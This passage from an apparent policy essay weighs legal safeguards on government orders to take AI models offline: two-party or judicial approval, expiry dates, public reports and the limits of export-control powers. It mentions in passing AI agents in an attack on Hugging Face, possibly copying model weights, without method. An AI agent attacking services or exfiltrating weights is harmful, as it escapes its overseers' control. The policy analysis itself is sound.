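| Fallback models | Harm to people who depend on the service | Almost none if switching is automatic; hours if officials wait for users to prepare |
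| Public reports | Hidden errors and favouritism | None if officials publish afterwards |

The 15 minutes for two-party authorisation is a guess. At the pace of the attack on Hugging Face, the agents would have taken another 40 actions in that time. The delay could matter a great deal if the agents were copying model weights, but it would hardly have mattered in June, when Anthropic took more than four hours to withdraw its models.

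The choice of the two parties matters as much as their number. Two cabinet secretaries can catch each other's mistakes, but they are a weak protection against political abuse because the president can dismiss them both. A judge on call would be more independent. American judges already issue some search warrants by telephone, so approval need not take days. If an official believes even an hour is too long to wait, the law could let the order take effect at once and require a judge to review it within, say, 24 hours. But a company might then lose its product for a day because of an order that a judge would have refused.

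An expiry date would have helped in June. With a 72-hour limit, the order would have lapsed at 5:21 p.m. on Monday 15 June unless Lutnick renewed it. To do so, he would have had to explain what was still dangerous, before the talks had reached an impasse. But a dangerous model should not come back online merely because an official missed a deadline, so a judge could extend the order briefly if the government showed that the danger remained.

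Public reports would make selective use easier to detect, since people could compare the evidence against one developer with what officials knew about the others. According to Krikorian, the administration instead told its own AI testing unit to stop publishing while the order was carried out. Officials might need to omit details of a jailbreak until the developer had fixed it, but they could still explain which standard they had applied.

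### The same power without a law

Opponents of shutdown laws worry about giving officials a political weapon, but supporters can reply that officials already have one. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with its voluntary testing programme, Kessler said that companies knew about the "tools at our disposal" (S&P Global, 2026). If Congress does nothing, a future commerce secretary can send another confidential letter with no expiry date, although a court might reject it.

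This is a persuasive argument for setting limits, but a shutdown law would not necessarily impose them. Giving the Secretary of Homeland Security a new power, as Lieu's bill would, does not by itself remove the Commerce Department's existing one. Officials who found the new conditions inconvenient could return to export controls. A clear legal power might also make shutdowns more common, because officials would worry less about losing in court. To limit the government's power, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to order a running model offline, and confine export controls to cases such as sending the weights abroad.
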